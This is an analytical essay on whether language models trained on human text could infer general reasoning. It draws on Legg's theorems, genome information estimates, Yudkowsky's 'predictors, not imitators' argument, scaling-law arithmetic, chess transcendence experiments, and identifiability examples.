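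Running time matters for the argument from simplicity priors. Solomonoff's prior ignores it, so his ideal learner could explain a page of mathematics by supposing that the author ran a short but impossibly slow search. A learner that people could build could not run that search, so it would need a procedure that is both short and efficient. The best evidence that such a procedure exists is the human brain, which often solves new problems within minutes.

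### What a short predictor must miss

A theorem in Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) seems to rule out such a procedure being fully general. Legg considered programs that read a string of 0s and 1s and always predict the next digit. A predictor "learns" a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proved that any computable predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n.

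The proof builds a sequence as Putnam did, by making each digit the opposite of the one the predictor predicts. That sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor of 1,000 bits must therefore fail on some sequence that a program of about 1,000 bits can generate, even with unlimited data and computing time.

But the theorem applies only to predictors that succeed on *every* sequence up to a given complexity, and a reasoner in our world may never meet most of those sequences. Legg's other results show that simple predictors can learn many complex sequences. For example, a very short program can learn to continue any repeating string, however long and random the repeated part is. A single short predictor can also learn every sequence generated by a program that outputs the nth digit in fewer than $2^n$ steps once n is large. After reading n digits, this predictor runs every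 program of up to n bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each and uses the first one that agrees with the data to predict the next digit.

So only sequences that are practically impossible to compute require a complex predictor. Human writing is very unlikely to be among them, since people produced it with brains that work in a reasonable time. The theorem therefore doesn't set a useful minimum length for a program that reasons as well as people do. But Legg's short predictor is much too slow to use, because after 100 digits it would have to run about $2^{101}$ programs for $2^{101}$ steps each.

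Short, fast procedures still face a limit. Legg pointed out that his argument also works for measures of complexity that include running time, because reversing a digit takes almost no time. Any short, fast predictor therefore fails on some sequence that can be generated by a program nearly as short and fast. Good ciphers seem to be practical examples, since a small program with a secret key can quickly produce digits that nobody without the key can predict. We still consider people general reasoners even though they can't predict these digits. The theorem thus rules out a short, fast procedure that learns everything, but allows one with roughly human abilities.

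Legg also proved a limit on mathematical proofs about predictors. In any consistent formal system that can express the claim, no proof can show that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to a given complexity once that complexity passes some threshold, probably around 1,000 bits. He concluded that developing very general prediction methods must eventually become mainly experimental. Human-level reasoning alone doesn't require that kind of proof, but the result is a reason not to expect a theorem to identify the right procedure.

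### What the genome can hold

Evolution has already produced a general reasoner, and the size of the human genome limits how much information evolution could have stored in DNA. The genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record, so the total is about 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. This is slightly more than a compact disc holds.

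With the genome figure of 6.2 billion bits, the break-even formula requires the reasoning hypothesis to save an average of 0.62 bits on each reasoning token, if one token in 1,000 depends on reasoning. It could do this by giving the correct token a probability of 0.77 where the shallow hypothesis gave 0.50. The required saving falls to 0.062 bits if one token in 100 depends on reasoning, and rises to 6.2 bits if only one in 10,000 does. To save 6.2 bits, the shallow hypothesis would typically have to give the correct token a probability of about 1 in 74 or less. The case for text therefore holds even with the genome figure if reasoning affects a reasonable share of tokens and shallow hypotheses predict those tokens badly.

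The figure is probably much too high in one respect, because the genome also describes livers, bones and immune systems, and much of it consists of repeated sequences that a good compression program could shorten. People also share most of their genome with chimpanzees, and the differences would take far fewer bits to write down. But the shorter description is useful only to a learner that already has a description of a chimpanzee, including a brain that can see, remember and plan.

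The figure is too low in other respects. DNA does nothing without a living cell to read it. In the invariance theorem's terms, the cell and its chemistry are the machine that interprets the program, so a fair comparison has to include its length. A developing human also needs a womb, a body and people to look after it.

We could try to include the interpreter by simulating all the chemistry from known physical laws. This would add little to the description beyond the starting state of a cell and its surroundings, but the running time would be impractically long. A human body has roughly $10^{28}$ atoms, and a simulation of its chemistry might need $10^{15}$ time steps for every second of life. Simulating twenty years would take more than $10^{51}$ updates of single atoms. Yet even if each update took a thousand operations, Levin's measure would add fewer than 200 bits for the running time,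 because it counts only the logarithm of the time. The simulation would score almost as well as a program that did the same job in an hour. For a description as long as the genome, Levin's measure penalizes slowness very weakly, so a practical learner also needs a fixed time limit.

A newborn also can't reason competently, and experience adds information that the genome doesn't contain. An adult brain has about 100 trillion connections between nerve cells, so recording one bit about each would take about 16,000 times as many bits as the genome holds. If general reasoning required a separate description of every connection, the full description would far exceed the 170 billion bits that our example corpus could justify.

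That much detail is probably unnecessary. Many connections must store memories, words and faces, but a shallow hypothesis also needs many stored facts, so only the difference in length between the two hypotheses matters. A hypothesis about text might also be a compact learning procedure that acquires its knowledge from earlier parts of the corpus, so that the knowledge adds nothing to the length of its description. The genome figure is relevant if the genome encodes such a procedure and if text can replace enough of the experience that people learn from. How much people start with, and how much experience children learn from, is a separate empirical question.

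### One mechanism

A genome-sized procedure would be easier to infer if its reasoning came from a single compact mechanism. The LessWrong entry *general intelligence* argues that the important question is what separates humans from chimpanzees, not why some people score higher on tests than others. Similarly, someone trying to build the first aeroplane should ask how birds fly at all rather than why one pigeon is faster than another.

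Thane Ruthenis's *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues that general intelligence has one underlying mechanism, which a system either has or lacks. Ruthenis compares it to Turing-completeness and to the rules of probability. A programming language is Turing-complete if it can express every possible computation, and a language that falls just short is fundamentally more limited. In probability theory, a few reasonable requirements leave only one consistent set of rules, so anything that reasons correctly under uncertainty has to follow them. Neither standard requires a complicated system.

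Ruthenis then argues that any capable agent would need something similar. An agent is much smaller than the world it lives in, so it can't keep track of every particle or person. It has to group things into simpler wholes, as when we treat many traders as a market. But markets follow different rules from traders, and the agent can't know in advance what the next useful grouping will be like. It therefore needs a general ability to form new concepts and plan with them. On this view, any other general intelligence would have to be general in the same way as people.

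The analogy with Turing-completeness only weakly supports the idea that general reasoning is simple. Programmable computers have been Turing-complete for decades, but that didn't make them good reasoners, because Turing-completeness concerns what a machine can calculate given enough memory and time. A person with pen and paper can also follow any calculation, but has to find a useful concept with a limited amount of paper. The argument shows why an agent would need new concepts, but not that one short procedure finds them all. Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that general intelligence is a unified capacity.

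The variety of human achievement is better evidence. Humans farm, write laws and do quantum mechanics, and they started doing most of these things too recently for a separate faculty to have evolved for each. Some of the machinery must therefore be shared, though it could be one algorithm or a dozen that work together.

### Several ideas

Benson-Tilsen thinks general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he lists gradient descent (improving something by many small downhill steps), recombination, probability distributions, universal computation and search as examples of significant ideas. He thinks these ideas mostly come from rare, deep thinkers and often depend on earlier ones, so adding researchers doesn't make them arrive much sooner.

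He points out that evolution found its designs through a very rich search. It varied many aspects of brains at once, over an immense time, and tested how whole organisms fared. If a small genetic change affects how a mind develops over 20 years, evolution can select for the result. He doubts that people could repeat the process with few resources. A simulated evolution would probably produce nothing interesting at first, and the shortcuts that made it feasible might also rule out the paths that mattered.

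Demski agreed that several ideas are probably necessary but expected them to be easier to find. Researchers who fail to improve an AI system can try again, and he thought repeated attempts could lead to a lot of progress. He also answered the comparison with scrap steel by arguing that a bridge becomes much more likely once people are trying to build one.

Benson-Tilsen's view that general reasoning needs several ideas is compatible with it having a very short description, because each example on his list takes only a few lines to write down once somebody has had the idea. His view mainly casts doubt on whether a search would find that description.

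Suppose the missing ideas take 10,000 bits to describe. A corpus could easily supply that much evidence. But if no part works without all the others, a blind search may have to test up to $2^{10{,}000}$ combinations. If the description can instead grow in 500 steps of 20 bits, each bringing a noticeable improvement, then each step needs at most about a million trials. The whole search then needs at most about 500 million.

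Evolution's search must have been closer to the second case, because it couldn't have tested more than a negligible fraction of the possible genomes. So there is at least one route to general reasoning whose intermediate stages were useful, or at least not fatal. But they were useful for surviving and raising offspring. This doesn't show that there is another route on which each stage improves the prediction of text.

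### Culture and many skills

Another possibility is that most human competence is learned from other people rather than built into the brain's starting design. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans owe their success mainly to accumulated culture. No single person invented written numerals, algebra and calculus, but a teenager can learn all of them in a few years. On this account, a modest difference in people's ability to learn from one another let useful knowledge build up over many generations.

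Chollet also argued in 2019 that people start with built-in expectations about objects, numbers, space and other agents, and that their intelligence is general only across the kinds of problem that suit human beings. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, offered a related view in a 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, describing intelligence as a search over many small programs. If he is right, a description of intelligence may consist mostly of those programs, even if the method for searching them is short.

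The historical record fits both explanations. Humans had brains of modern size for many thousands of years before they built cities. Ruthenis takes this to mean that a general mechanism can exist for a long time before its effects become obvious, since it needs practice and resources. Someone who favours the cultural explanation can say that people first had to accumulate enough knowledge. The two explanations differ on what a chimpanzee lacks. If it mainly lacks accumulated knowledge, an animal with a somewhat better way of passing on discoveries might have followed the same path as humans. If it lacks a mechanism for using unfamiliar concepts, better communication would not have been enough, because the animal couldn't have used most of what it received.

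A large enough collection of skills can also look like a general mechanism. In Ruthenis's example, a language model is told that the invented word "vulpnftj" equals −1 and correctly adds three to it. The model could do this with a ready-made routine for equations that works with any variable name. More abstract routines might select the kind of equation to solve or the kind of mathematics to do. Ruthenis thinks language models work entirely this way, so they adapt to new material only in ways they have already learned. Few ordinary questions would distinguish such a model from one with a general mechanism.

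If the cultural account is right, a learner could acquire much of human competence from text without inferring a hidden mechanism, because people have written down a great deal of their accumulated knowledge. But such a learner might acquire only that knowledge and not the ability to add to it, which general reasoning requires.

The stock could still make that ability much easier to find. Chedid describes a 1985 proposal by Solomonoff for speeding up universal search, in which the searcher keeps its earlier solutions and writes new programs as lists of references to them. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *The New AI* describes a similar method, in which experience with earlier problems changes the probabilities that guide later searches. With a library of 1,024 procedures, each reference takes ten bits, so a solution that would need 1,000 bits from scratch might take five references, or 50 bits. If that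 solution runs in a million steps, the computer that might have needed 80 billion years to find a 100-bit program could find it in under an hour.

A corpus is full of procedures that could go into such a library, from long division to proof by contradiction, so a short method for combining them might solve many new problems without being a powerful reasoner by itself. But if a problem needs a concept that isn't a short combination of those in the library, the description becomes long again, and so does the search.

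## Does predicting human text require general reasoning?

A simplicity prior favours general reasoning only if the reasoning improves enough predictions, so the case for text also depends on what prediction demands. One common objection is that it can't demand more intelligence than people have, because people wrote the text. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, replied that this confuses writing a text with predicting it. (GPTs are the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT.)

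### Harder to predict than to write

If somebody asks you to make up a nonsense word, any nonsense word will do. Predicting your word is much harder, because a predictor has to give a high probability to the particular word you are about to choose.

Yudkowsky's clearest example uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of fixed length. A computer can run the function forwards almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to run a good one backwards. Suppose a web page lists hashes, each followed by its plaintext, the text that went into the function. The page's author chose the plaintexts first and calculated the hashes from them, but a language model sees each hash first and has to predict the plaintext from it. If each plaintext is eight random lowercase letters, a model that gives every possible string equal probability has a prediction loss of about 38 bits per plaintext,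 while one that could reverse the function would have almost none.

Ordinary text can pose the same problem. To predict the results section of a scientific paper, a model would have to foresee something the researchers may have needed an experiment to find out. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives an example that it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors who don't understand a new disease record that a bat farmer arrived with a cough and later developed a fever. A model can guess "fever" because the word often appears near "cough", but to keep improving its predictions over many such notes, it would eventually need something like a theory of the disease.

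Human mistakes are also harder to predict than to make. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who knows a person well enough to reproduce their errors on stage, without necessarily being as prone to error herself. According to notes by Eli, a forum user, on an earlier version of the argument, a Go program that beats the master Shusaku is easier to build than one that imitates him well enough to fool a scholar.

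Yudkowsky concluded that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if GPTs solved it by thinking the way humans do. The examples support at least part of this. A model that predicts as well as the cleverest writer could still lower its loss, so the training objective itself keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level.

### The world implied by the text

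In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus made a broader claim. According to janus, a learner can get more from a dataset than the ability of the most capable of its contributors, and the limit is "the conditional structure of the universe implicated by their sum". *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) quotes this central passage and disputes the claim.

"Conditional structure" here means relationships of the form "if this happened, then that is more likely". For example, one person's diary might record winter storms in a port and another's ledger might list grain prices there, with neither writer noticing that storms made grain more expensive. A model that learned this connection from many such documents could better predict the prices in a new ledger that mentioned a storm. It would have learned something from the corpus as a whole that no single writer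 knew. janus acknowledged that such knowledge might be hard to extract.

The order in which people write things down can also make prediction harder, as Tom Shlomi pointed out in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. A report of a chess game may give the winner before the moves. A good enough predictor could start from the words "white wins" and produce moves that make this likely, even if no player in the corpus was that good. Shlomi doubted that anyone would get extreme forms of this ability from a GPT, which he attributed to limits on training and model design rather than to the loss function.

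Both arguments mainly support the information claim. They show that text contains evidence about things no writer understood, and that a perfect predictor would use that evidence. Neither shows that a learner people could build would learn to use it.

### What a perfect predictor needs, and what a model learns

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made this objection in the comments. He agreed that some predictions require superhuman abilities, but said this "does not inform us about what GPT-x will learn". People try to predict lottery numbers, but we learn very little about people from the abilities they would need to succeed.

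Kulveit also rejected the comparison with being human. Brains have to predict what their senses will report, among other things, and that task has no upper limit either. A friend of his helped analyse the particle collisions that led to the discovery of the Higgs boson, so the friend's brain had to model the output of an enormously complicated detector. If a task with no upper limit were enough to produce unlimited intelligence, people would already have it. Kulveit thought the relevant differences between brains and GPTs were in the data they receive, how they are built and what limits them. Both have to allocate limited resources.

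This point about resources partly supports the case for inferring general intelligence from text. Yudkowsky's actress is more capable than the people whose errors she predicts, but Kulveit noted that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to run the process that causes it. If a student always forgets to carry the one, a model can predict the student's sums by adding without carrying. A limited predictor might therefore learn procedures quite similar to human ones, including human ways of reasoning. It would waste its resources trying to predict people's random slips.

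Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, illustrated the objection with a variant of rock paper scissors. The player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher. Perfect play requires breaking the cipher, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. Yet a trained player that wins a third of its games has learned nothing impressive, because random play does equally well.

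The example also shows why a possible reduction in loss may never influence training. Someone who can't break the cipher gives each of the three moves a probability of one third and has a loss of about 1.58 bits per round. If partial knowledge of the cipher reveals nothing about the move, it doesn't lower the loss, so improvement in small steps never leads towards the solution. Partial understanding does help in predicting much human reasoning, since someone who understands half of a proof can often predict some of its lines. Whether this is enough for training to find the rest depends on the training method.

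Christiano agreed that GPTs are best thought of as predictors and would become much smarter than humans in the limit, but he doubted that the limit mattered much. He thought GPT-4's loss was nowhere near it, and that reaching that loss on its task was probably much easier than reaching human performance on the human task. Another commenter defended Yudkowsky's post as an answer to people who think a model trained on the internet can't be smarter than the internet, a view the commenter had heard from skilled Google engineers. The post does answer them, but it leaves open how close real training gets to the limit.

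### A hundredth of a bit

The loss itself suggests how much pressure training puts on a model to reason. Suppose 5 tokens in every 1,000 depend on an inference, and a model that reasons saves 2 bits on each of them. Saving 2 bits means quadrupling the probability of the right token, for example from 0.2 to 0.8. The effect on the average is nevertheless tiny:

$$\frac{5}{1000}\times 2 = 0.01 \text{ bits per token.}$$

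In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a formula that estimates a model's loss from its number of parameters and the amount of text it trains on. For their model Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 2.8 bits per token. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens would lower the loss by about 0.07 bits, roughly seven times the 0.01 bits that reasoning saves in the example. Later researchers disputed the formula's constants, but their estimates also give a gain several times larger than the saving from reasoning.

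A model could also save the same 0.01 bits by saving a twentieth of a bit on a fifth of all tokens. Slightly better guesses about a writer's punctuation and favourite words might be enough. If a model has limited capacity, we should expect it to start with the savings that need the least capacity.

The commenter Ward A used the text "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of" to show how the loss differs from what people care about. A person testing the model checks whether it answers "Kenya", but training also scored the model on "rainy" and "capital", with equal weight. Ward A took this as a reason to think that tests designed around human interests underestimate models, which have also learned to predict the rest of the text. It is equally a reason not to infer reasoning from a low loss, since most of the loss comes from tokens that need little reasoning.

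As a model learns the easier patterns in text, the saving from reasoning becomes a larger share of the loss that can still be removed. According to Hoffmann's formula, further scaling could remove at most about 0.36 bits of Chinchilla's loss, and a saving of 0.01 bits from reasoning would be about a thirty-sixth of that. For a model with a hundred times as many parameters and a hundred times as much text, only about 0.09 bits would be left to remove, and the same saving would be about a ninth. This extrapolates far beyond the models Hoffmann's team trained, but it suggests that a model might learn to reason late, after it has learned most of what is easier.

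A small average per token can still add up to strong evidence. Over ten trillion tokens, 0.01 bits per token comes to 100 billion bits, about 16 times the genome figure. But a neural network may never reach the hypothesis that this evidence favours.

### Does ability stop at the writers' level?

Even if a model learns to reason from text, its abilities might level off near those of the people who wrote it. Cunningham (2023) asked in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* whether systems that reached human performance largely by learning to predict what humans would do can exceed it.

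*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes the theory that brains learn by constantly predicting the next piece of sensory data, and calls this a very close analogue of predicting the next token. But people who believe there is a ceiling on what models can learn from human text sometimes argue that an animal can always learn more from its data, because there is always more of the physical world to understand. A model, in their view, has little left to learn from text once it understands everything the writers understood.

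Human text includes records of the world as well as people's ideas about it. Doctors' notes, for example, can contain evidence about a disease that none of the doctors understood, and the same is true of weather tables, price lists and experimental results. But a model trained only on written records can't make new observations to test an explanation, as someone with senses can. A doctor who suspects that damp barns cause the disease can examine someone who works in a damp barn without bats. If every patient in the notes had been near both damp barns and bats, a model trained on those notes couldn't tell which caused the disease. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* argues that even perfect Bayesian inference may remain very uncertain about what caused a text, especially when the text is noisy and has many authors, and that this is why science relies on experiments.

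*The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* gives another reason to expect a ceiling, this time on what a model writes. Suppose a base model had somehow worked out how to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, and someone prompted it with "The solution to alignment is". People who write about alignment on the internet say that nobody has solved it, so an accurate predictor would continue in the same way and leave out the solution. Presenting the text as part of a textbook published in 2050 may not help either, because on today's internet such a text is more likely to come from a discussion of prompts or a very strange forum than from a real textbook with the answer. A prompt that did produce the solution might need to contain so much information that its author could almost have derived the answer alone.

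If this is right, ordinary output is a poor test of what a base model can do, because a model more capable than the writers would still write like them. Better prediction could even make its answers worse. Children who have just learned the past-tense rule say "goed" until they learn the exception. A model might similarly overgeneralise from its data and become smarter than the writers, then lose this ability as it fits the data more closely.

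But a ceiling at the human level would not be an objection to learning general reasoning from text, since the writers were general reasoners. The essay considers whether a corpus implies the mental processes of the people who wrote it, which would presumably be enough for human-level general intelligence, and calls the matter uncertain. Demski also accepted something like a human ceiling for pretraining alone. The ceiling argument is mainly about superhuman ability, and it bears less directly on the dispute over reasoning. A model that outperforms all its sources must have done something other than copy one of them, which might be reasoning but could also be something simpler.

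### Averaging out mistakes

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, a reader called titotal imagined a very advanced GPT that had learned from every human game of chess but from no games played by computers. It would have to model the psychology of players like Magnus Carlsen, but titotal expected Stockfish, a leading chess program, to beat it easily.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues ran a more modest experiment of this kind in *Transcendence* (2024). They took about a billion game records from the chess site Lichess and trained small language models, with 50 million parameters each, to predict the next character. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. The records gave the moves and the result but not the players' ratings, and the models were not given the rules or a board. Each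 model then played 300 games against Stockfish at three levels of difficulty, and it lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

The results depended on temperature, a setting that controls how a model chooses from its probabilities. At temperature 1, the model picks each move with the probability it assigned to that move. Lower temperatures favour the most likely moves. If three moves have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Near zero, the model almost always plays the most likely move.

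At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The first was therefore rated several hundred points above the best players in its training data. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the players it was trained on.

Zhang and colleagues explain the gain as a kind of majority vote. If each player finds the best move in a position 40 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of six bad moves at random, a model that copies the players exactly will do the same. But each bad move has a probability of only 10 per cent, so at a very low temperature the model plays the best move almost every time. If 60 per cent of the players instead fall into the same trap, lowering the temperature makes the model fall into it almost every time, so the method strengthens mistakes that players share.

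They also proved that a model that copies the probabilities exactly cannot beat the best player in their setting, where every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. The model's average score is then the average of the players' scores, which can't exceed the highest of them. The improvement therefore depends on the low temperature.

More detailed measurements fit this explanation. In 100 games played by the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 increased the share of moves that matched Stockfish's top move from about 23 to 30 per cent. The estimated chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. Presumably many weak players blunder in those positions, each in a different way.

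To explain why the effect vanished at 1500, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who does the same. The stronger players' mistakes would then have more in common. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, moves varied less in the games of players rated up to 1500 than in the other two sets. This is reasonable support, but it comes from only three sets of games, and the measurement leaves out most positions in the middle of a game because they occur only once.

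Those unique positions also show that the model did more than choose the most common move in its data. When a position appears only once, there is no majority to follow, so the model must have applied what it learned from similar positions. That takes generalisation, though not necessarily any new idea about chess. Zhang and colleagues say their results show the removal of errors and are not evidence of novel abstract reasoning. The models also played far below Stockfish's higher levels, as titotal would have expected.

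### Combining what different people know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied averaging and two other ways for a model to outperform its sources. They invented many facts about fictional people and places, gave simulated experts partial or mistaken knowledge of them, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. Averaging worked even better than in the chess experiment. When 100 experts each had only 20 per cent of the facts right, the model answered more than 80 per cent correctly because the experts' errors were independent.

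The next method is called skill selection. A model can give a lawyer's answer to a legal question and a doctor's answer to a medical one. Suppose each specialist is right 90 per cent of the time in their own field and 30 per cent in the other's. On a test split equally between law and medicine, each scores 60 per cent. If specialists write 80 per cent of the text about their own fields, a model that reproduces their mixture of answers scores 78 per cent, which is better than either of them. If the two write equally often about both fields, the model scores 60 per cent, no better than either specialist. The method therefore depends on people writing more about what they know. In the experiment, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only one per cent of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about their own subjects.

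A chatbot can discuss both cryptography and Dostoevsky better than most people can by selecting whose writing to draw on for each subject. This works when at least one person in the corpus already knew the answer. Reasoning becomes necessary when the answer requires combining facts that no single person knew.

Abreu and colleagues tested this with pairs of linked facts. For example, one expert might know which company employs a woman, and another might know where that company has its headquarters. The model had to combine the two facts to answer where the woman's employer is based. They trained it on the separate facts and on 80,000 combinations for which a single expert knew both facts, then tested it on combinations for which no expert knew both. The model recalled the separate facts almost perfectly but answered only 34 per cent of the new combinations correctly. Simple shortcuts, such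 as giving the most common answer of the right type, would have scored about 20 per cent.

The model's score rose to over 60 per cent when it could first write down the intermediate fact. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns combination back into selection, since each step then requires something that one expert knew. Rewording the separate facts in various ways raised the score only from 34 to 37 per cent.

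The result is some evidence, though weak, that the model can combine knowledge, and it also shows that this can be hard to learn. If each answer takes about 13 bits to store, memorising 80,000 of them takes about a million bits, while a rule for looking up one fact and then another should be far shorter. A learner with a strong preference for short descriptions would adopt the rule and apply it everywhere, but the model evidently did so only in part. It also did not have to invent the rule, because the training data contained tens of thousands of examples of its use. Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover "skill discovery", in which a model finds an ability that none of its sources had.

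Demski's "deductive closure" extends this kind of combination to all human knowledge. A doctor, a chemist and a historian might each know one premise of a conclusion that nobody has drawn. Demski expected a system that reached the closure to answer questions of expertise better than all human experts, at least where the answers don't require the creativity that Benson-Tilsen thinks is missing. But even a million facts form about 500 billion pairs and about 170 million billion sets of three, and most of these yield no interesting conclusion, so a reasoner has to know which ones to try.

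Pretraining helps only indirectly with that choice. It rewards a model for predicting conclusions that somebody wrote down, so the model practises on combinations that people have already made. It must then apply the same method to combinations that nobody has made, for which the corpus contains no answer. Partly for this reason, Demski expected progress towards the closure to come from later training, such as reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and perhaps from techniques not yet developed. In 2025 he also had doubts about the models he had used. They explained category theory well but made basic mistakes when he asked for a slightly new application, like students who had memorised a textbook without doing the exercises. He had not yet tried this with models trained to reason at length.

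### Inferring rules that nobody wrote

Deduction draws out what known premises already imply. Demski also proposed an "inductive closure", which adds general rules inferred from particular cases. A system would deduce what it could from existing knowledge, look for patterns in the results, deduce more from those patterns, and so on. His evidence was Treutlein and colleagues' experiment with the unnamed function.

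This example comes closest to the kind of inference that the case for text requires. The doctors' notes don't contain a theory of the disease, so a model that finds one can't have got it by averaging the doctors' theories or combining their stated premises. Nobody has written down a full description of how people reason, either. A model that learned how people reason from a corpus would have to infer it from many examples of reasoning, just as it would infer the theory of the disease from the patients.

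A model might also get much of the benefit without such a description. Christiano asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or by predicting it. For example, a model forecasting the outcome of a news story might produce a forecast directly, or it might predict how a person would reason step by step and arrive at that person's conclusion. If the second method works better, some of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps that people wrote down. Those steps lead to correct answers for the same reasons they do when people use them.

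Christiano thought the direct method would sometimes work better, because a model picks up a lot of unspoken knowledge that people lack about news stories. But he expected imitating human steps to be the most useful way to apply models to most economically important tasks, at least until models came much closer to the best possible prediction. A model can copy those steps only if people wrote enough of them down.

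## Does written text record enough of how people think?

People write down only a small part of what they think. Benson-Tilsen gave this as his reason for doubting that training data captures the core algorithms of intelligence. In the 2025 dialogue, he argued that nearly all mathematicians publish results but leave out most of how they found them, or clean it up afterwards. Readers see a series of leaps without the failed ideas, the combinations the mathematician briefly considered and dropped, or the small mental habits that led the mathematician to drop one idea and keep another.

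He named George Pólya, Jacques Hadamard and Mikhail Gromov as rare exceptions among mathematicians because they did write about how people find ideas. Even their accounts leave a lot out. Pólya's *How to Solve It* (1945) advises readers who are stuck to look for a related problem they have already solved. This is good advice, but it doesn't explain how an experienced mathematician picks the right one out of thousands.

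Writers could have reported some of the missing material, such as their failed attempts, but they are unable to describe other parts. Benson-Tilsen thought a proper description of the inner process might take a centuries-long intellectual project, and noted that nobody has discovered by introspection how long the brain takes to reabsorb serotonin. This example only weakly supports his argument, because a reasoner that runs on a computer may not need facts about serotonin. A better example is a chess player who feels that a move is bad before being able to say why. Ruling out options this way affects how well people reason, but a player who tried to write everything down would still leave it out.

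He concluded that only "emanations of emanations" of the process reach the data. But even faint traces can be evidence. Suppose a mathematician sees 16 plausible ways to attack a problem, tests them in her head and writes up the one that works. A model that can't tell which approach will work gives each a probability of 1/16 and incurs a loss of four bits when the proof commits to one. A model that could test the approaches internally would avoid most of that loss. The finished proof therefore provides some evidence for a procedure that discards bad approaches, even though it doesn't show any being discarded.

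That omission probably matters more for search than for evidence. If a test takes 20 mental steps, and a model that gets ten of them right still guesses no better than chance, the four bits may never influence training. Christiano's game with the encrypted moves has the same difficulty.

Demski replied that a learner needs less evidence for a procedure it can represent more easily. In the example, if each such proof supplies four new bits of evidence, a learner that starts 1,000 bits away from the pruning procedure needs 250 proofs to reach it, while one that starts a million bits away needs 250,000. So weak traces may be enough if the procedure is easy for the learner to represent.

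But he agreed that a person's writing gives very little access to the inner workings of their mind, and said that GPTs a few orders of magnitude larger would still not predict authors by simulating their brains. He allowed that the mind's "mental language" might be so alien to language models that they would take decades to master it, though he didn't expect this. He thought models could pick up some of the habits of thought involved in creativity, even if they never recovered the mechanisms behind them.

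### Different procedures, the same text

Statisticians would call this a problem of identifiability. A learner can infer a hidden feature of a data source only if changing that feature would change which data are likely. If two ways of thinking lead people to write exactly the same things, a learner cannot work out from any amount of their writing which one they used.

Suppose a corpus contains the products of all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers and no other multiplication. One hypothesis is a table of those 8,100 answers, and another is long multiplication. Both give every answer in the corpus, but long multiplication also gives 56,088 for 123 × 456, which is not in the table.

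A simplicity prior favors the procedure for long multiplication over the table of answers. No answer in the table exceeds 9,801, so each takes at most 14 bits, and the whole table takes about 113,000 bits. The procedure needs the 100 products of single digits, at seven bits each, plus rules for carrying, shifting and adding. If those rules take 2,300 bits, the procedure takes 3,000 bits in total, so the prior favors it by about 110,000 bits.

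A hypothesis that is harder to rule out is "use long multiplication for two-digit numbers and answer zero for anything longer". If the extra test of length takes 30 bits, the simplicity prior favours the unrestricted procedure by about a billion to one. That is enough for an ideal learner to choose the unrestricted procedure, but a learner with a weaker or less consistent preference for simplicity might choose either.

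Printed working also distinguishes long multiplication from a table of answers. For 47 × 86, a schoolbook might show 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 80 = 3,760 before adding them to get 4,042. A table of answers doesn't contain the seven digits of 282 and 3,760. Encoding them takes about 23 bits if every digit is treated as equally likely, while long multiplication predicts them exactly. Over all 8,100 problems, the difference comes to more than 100,000 bits. A larger table could store the working too, but its description would be even longer.

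The working also shows how few parts the procedure has. Each problem uses four products of single digits, so the corpus contains 32,400 examples of only 100 different products. But the rules "write two rows" and "write one row for each digit of the second number" agree on every two-digit problem, and only the second works for 123 × 456. A learner that sees the working therefore still needs a suitable prior to go beyond the corpus.

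A learner does not always have to find the procedure that people used, because different procedures can give the same answers. The ancient Egyptians, for example, multiplied by doubling. To find 13 × 24, they doubled 24 repeatedly to get 48, 96 and 192, then added 24, 96 and 192, because 13 is 1 + 4 + 8. Long multiplication also gives 312, and the two methods agree on every pair of whole numbers. A corpus of answers alone therefore does not show which method its writers used, but a learner that picked the wrong one would still get the right answers, though it might take longer.

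So being unable to tell which procedure produced the text does harm only when the rival procedures disagree outside the corpus, as the table and long multiplication do. Benson-Tilsen's argument makes it very plausible that text can't identify how people think. To show that text can't yield general reasoning, he would also have to show that most of the other procedures that fit the text fail on new problems.

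Many of the procedures a model learns from text may well work on ordinary text but fail where a person's would not. Demski accepted, for example, that a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, would be unable to match nested parentheses beyond some depth, even if it were many times the size of a human brain. A person can keep matching them with effort.

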